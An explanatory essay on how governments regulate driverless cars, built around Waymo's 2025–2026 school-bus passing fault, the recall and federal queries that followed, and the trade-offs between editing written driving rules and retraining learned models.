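Compensation comes after somebody gets hurt, but governments also regulate driverless cars before that happens. They can prescribe how a car must behave, how safe it must be overall, or what its maker must do to manage risk.

| Law | What it mainly prescribes |
|---|---|
| California | Behaviour, through ordinary traffic law, and a permit process |
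| Texas | Behaviour, through ordinary traffic law, and an authorisation process |
| Great Britain | A level of safety, with an authorisation process |
| Germany | Behaviour and an approval process |
| Draft UN regulation | A process and a level of safety |

In the US, states write traffic rules and license drivers, while NHTSA regulates vehicles and can seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk. The way a driverless car drives is part of the vehicle, so illegally passing one school bus can lead to both a local ticket and a federal investigation.

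California police used to have nobody to ticket when they stopped a driverless car. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024 and in effect since July 2026, lets an officer send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must report the notice to the California DMV. The notice carries no fine, but the DMV controls the permit the company needs to operate.

Since 2017, Texas has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when applying traffic law. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, also requires companies to get state authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially. In *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, DeGeurin (2026) reports that as many as five Waymo cars in Austin blocked police and emergency crews responding to a shooting. After such incidents, Texas moved to require licensing, emergency response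 plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

The threat of losing its authorisation probably matters more to a company than the tickets. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Austin's school district issued numerous $300 tickets. Even if each of the first 19 violations had led to a ticket, the total would have been $5,700. That is negligible for a company of Waymo's size, and losing permission to operate in Texas would affect it far more.

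Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car must be able to drive itself "safely and legally" to be authorised. The Act defines "safely" as driving to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a car can qualify even if it will sometimes break a rule. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is close to the standard Sartor and colleagues proposed.

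The Act also makes an authorised company responsible for keeping each car up to this standard after release, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how many infractions the regulator will accept.

German law prescribes more of the driving itself. The 2021 law requires cars to obey traffic rules and refer certain violations to a technical supervisor. Under the same law, the federal vehicle authority approves the type of vehicle, and a state authority approves the area where it will operate.

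In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft global regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The draft concentrates on makers, who would have to run a safety management system, present evidence that their cars are safe, pass tests, and monitor the cars after release. The target is for the cars to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

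The draft has two versions because countries belong to different UN vehicle agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, which covers Europe and Japan, members that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the US, each member decides how to bring the text into its own law. Even if the June vote approved it, the version for the 1958 agreement could not bind anyone by early December, because members first have six months to object.

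The response to a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus would depend on what the law regulates. Under a law about behaviour, each pass is a violation. A regulator enforcing a level of safety would need to know how often the cars pass stopped buses and how dangerous the passes are. A regulator supervising the company's process would look at how quickly the company noticed the problem and whether its repair worked.

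### How a software update broke the school-bus rule

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars were also meant to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The two aims conflict if a car waiting for a school bus determines that it is blocking the bus.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that the problem began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars had already been avoiding impeding priority vehicles for some time without causing this problem. After the release, some waiting cars classified themselves as impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

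| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a correction outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the correction on all 3,067 affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
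| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin passes a school bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the correction was adequate |

In a rulebook, this would be a ranking error, with "don't impede a priority vehicle" overriding "stay stopped for a school bus". The error did no visible harm until the new prediction method meant that cars more often classified themselves as being in the way. Waymo's cars could then break the school-bus rule without any change to the rule itself.

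The correction stopped cars from prioritizing moving out of the way over staying stopped. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and knew of no collisions. Before deciding on a recall, its safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps estimate the added danger, but it measures the cars against typical drivers, which is a lower standard than careful ones.

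The Atlanta case that prompted the federal investigation may have had a different cause. In its October 2025 notice, NHTSA described a Waymo car that stopped and then drove round the front of a school bus and down its left side. The car passed the extended crossing arm and stop arm, and came close to children getting off. According to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that this kept the car from detecting the signals.

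If that explanation is right, the failure began with perception, and a better ranking wouldn't have helped. Waymo's November release may have addressed this problem too, since it included other improvements around school buses, but the recall report doesn't describe them.

### Incidents after the correction

TechCrunch reported that at least five violations came after the update of 17 November. Waymo tested its software with Austin's school buses in December, but the district's total had reached 24 by 20 January 2026, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

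School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school, according to Education Week (2026). In an email about the Austin district's letter, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped service at those times or planned to, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but said it would not suspend service because it believed the software fix was sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

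In one of the later violations, on the morning of 12 January, a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) has the most detailed account. In daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo car coming towards a school bus was the first vehicle to stop. The bus had red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car still sent a query about whether the signals were active, and drove on after an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".

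The November correction would not have prevented this error. It changed what a car does after identifying a bus as signalling, but here a human had told the car that the bus wasn't signalling. The error is hard to classify as a failure of rules, perception or learned behaviour. The car stopped correctly and its cameras presumably captured the bus, but its procedure allowed it to drive on after one wrong answer.

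A stricter written rule could guard against that mistake. Once a car has detected an extended stop arm, it could stay stopped until it detects the arm folding away, even if an assistant tells it to go. A false detection might then leave the car stuck, so the company could let two assistants override the rule if they agree. That would take some time, but a school bus usually stops for only a minute or so.

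Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. This is evidence that the offence is common, but it doesn't show that a careful driver would commit it. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this preliminary account in March 2026, and according to Bot Mutiny it was still investigating the school-bus incidents in November.

### What the November query can establish

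NHTSA closed its first investigation on 6 November 2026 and replaced it with recall query RQ26006. The query covers 2,895 cars, nearly three-quarters of Waymo's vehicles (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. It will assess whether the correction was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

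Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket. Waymo's own monitoring revealed the first known violation, which happened on 22 September 2025 and led to no citation.

The correction may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the later period was much longer. The cars drove with the faulty release for about nine weeks after its wide deployment, while almost a year passed between the correction and the query. If NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, for example, with 40 in those nine weeks and 60 in about 35 school weeks afterwards, the weekly average would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.7.

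Waymo's fleet was also driving more. NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at about two million miles a week in October 2025, and Waymo reported more than four million by February 2026. If the higher figure applied throughout the later period, the hypothetical rate per mile would have fallen by about four-fifths. But if all 60 later incidents happened in the 15 weeks before March, there would have been four a week, only slightly fewer than before.

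NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't do the real calculation. A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that a repair failed.

Waymo's account of the original fault is specific and plausible, but the causes of most later incidents are still unknown. They could include missed signals, wrong answers from assistants, or a conflict between rules that the correction didn't cover. Waymo also hasn't said whether the faulty priority was a written instruction or a tendency in a trained model. It wrote that the system "reasoned" that it should proceed, which could describe either.

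A later recall shows that a maker, too, may have trouble telling these causes apart. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars entered motorway construction zones at speed because they wrongly prioritised other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. Fixing the first fault would mean changing the car's priorities, while fixing the second would mean improving its perception. The fault could be even harder to locate in an end-to-end system, such as the Tesla software that NHTSA is investigating over red-light violations.

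### Editing a rule or retraining a model

Waymo finished installing its correction 56 days after the first known violation. The first 38 days passed before it decided to release the correction, because engineers had to notice that violations were increasing, find the cause, and develop and test a fix. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

Once engineers have found the mistake, they may need only minutes to edit a written priority. Retraining takes longer because they also need examples of the right behaviour, and recordings of signalling school buses are scarce compared with those of ordinary traffic. They can simulate more examples, but then need to check that the simulated lights and stop arms resemble real ones. The computing may not take long, since Apple's self-play model trained in under ten days.

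Whether a car's rules were written by hand or learned from data, a company can limit where the car drives while it develops a fix. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. They might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). Waymo changed the scope of its operations while it developed the full remedy, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026).

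A similar limit around Austin's schools would have been a sensible precaution. Waymo would have lost some rides at busy times and some trips would have taken longer, but its cars would have encountered fewer school buses even before anyone identified the fault. Waymo had less reason to set such a limit if it was confident in its correction, but that confidence was harder to justify once violations continued.

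Editing and retraining can both have side effects. Suppose a Waymo car is waiting for a school bus when an ambulance comes up behind it. As the recall report describes the corrected priority, the car won't rank getting out of the way above staying still. That protects the children but may delay the ambulance. An engineer who reads the new rule can spot the problem and add an exception, perhaps letting the car pull over without passing the bus.

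A retrained model may contain no written rule for engineers to inspect. Training on many more school buses could teach the car to stop for ordinary city buses as well. It could also make the car worse at something unrelated, because training adjusts weights that many behaviours share. Researchers call severe cases "catastrophic forgetting". Engineers can reduce the risk by mixing old examples with the new ones, but they still have to test whether the car still handles the old situations correctly.

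The amount of testing a change needs depends on how many rules it could affect. By the same calculation as for red lights, showing that a car breaks a rule in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 encounters without a violation. That comes to about 15,000 encounters if a written edit can affect only five rules, and about 600,000 if retraining could affect all of a 200-rule code. A simulator could run either number, though the results would depend on how realistic it is.

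The school-bus fault shows the risk of retesting only the part of the software that changed. Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do, and the fault appeared in how its cars waited for buses. A test of prediction accuracy alone could easily have missed it. Engineers can trace which written rules use a changed prediction, but once several parts of the software interact, they need to retest the whole car after even a small edit.

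### New laws and new borders

Even software that works correctly has to be updated when traffic laws change. Jian and colleagues point out that revisions take effect on specific dates, so cars have to switch promptly to the new requirements. For example, the part of Rule 170 about pedestrians waiting to cross took effect on 29 January 2022.

With written rules, a programmer could prepare for this in advance. Leaving out the other conditions of Rule 170, the change might look like this:

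`should_give_way(A, P) :- waiting_to_cross(P), today(D), D >= 20220129.`

A rule can include the date it takes effect. For example, a car should give way to a waiting pedestrian if the date is 29 January 2022 or later. The company could install this rule beforehand, and it would stay inactive until that date. Installing it early helps because updates don't reach every car at once. Waymo's school-bus correction took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. If that update had started on the day a new law took effect, some cars would have followed the old law for almost two weeks.

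A driving model that learned by imitating people is harder to update for a new law. Recordings from before the change show drivers following the old rule, and recordings from afterwards may show many drivers who haven't heard of the new one. Engineers could train a replacement model and activate it when the law takes effect. They could also train one model on both versions of the rule and give it the current one as an input, much as Apple's model receives the weights that set its driving style.

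The same problem arises when rules differ between places rather than changing over time. The Austin street where the remote assistant gave the wrong answer has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no physical divider. The Waymo car was approaching the school bus from the opposite direction, and Texas law required it to stop. Section 22454 of the California Vehicle Code doesn't require drivers to stop for a school bus on the other side of a road with at least two lanes each way. A model trained on California driving could therefore learn the wrong habit for Texas, although this difference probably didn't cause the Austin violation, since the car did stop at first.

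The rules differ more abroad. In Germany, drivers may pass a school bus standing at a stop with its hazard lights on, but only at walking pace and at a safe distance. In Britain, the Highway Code advises drivers to take care and go slowly. A system with written rules can store a separate rule for each place and select one based on the car's location. A learned driver would need the jurisdiction as an input, and enough examples to learn that the same kind of bus requires different behaviour there.

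However, Jian and colleagues describe logic-based rule bases as labour-intensive to build and costly to maintain when regulations change. Each new state or country adds rules that may interact with existing ones. Retraining avoids some of the coding, but the company still needs someone to follow changes in the law, because engineers have to know how the car should now behave before they can train or test it.
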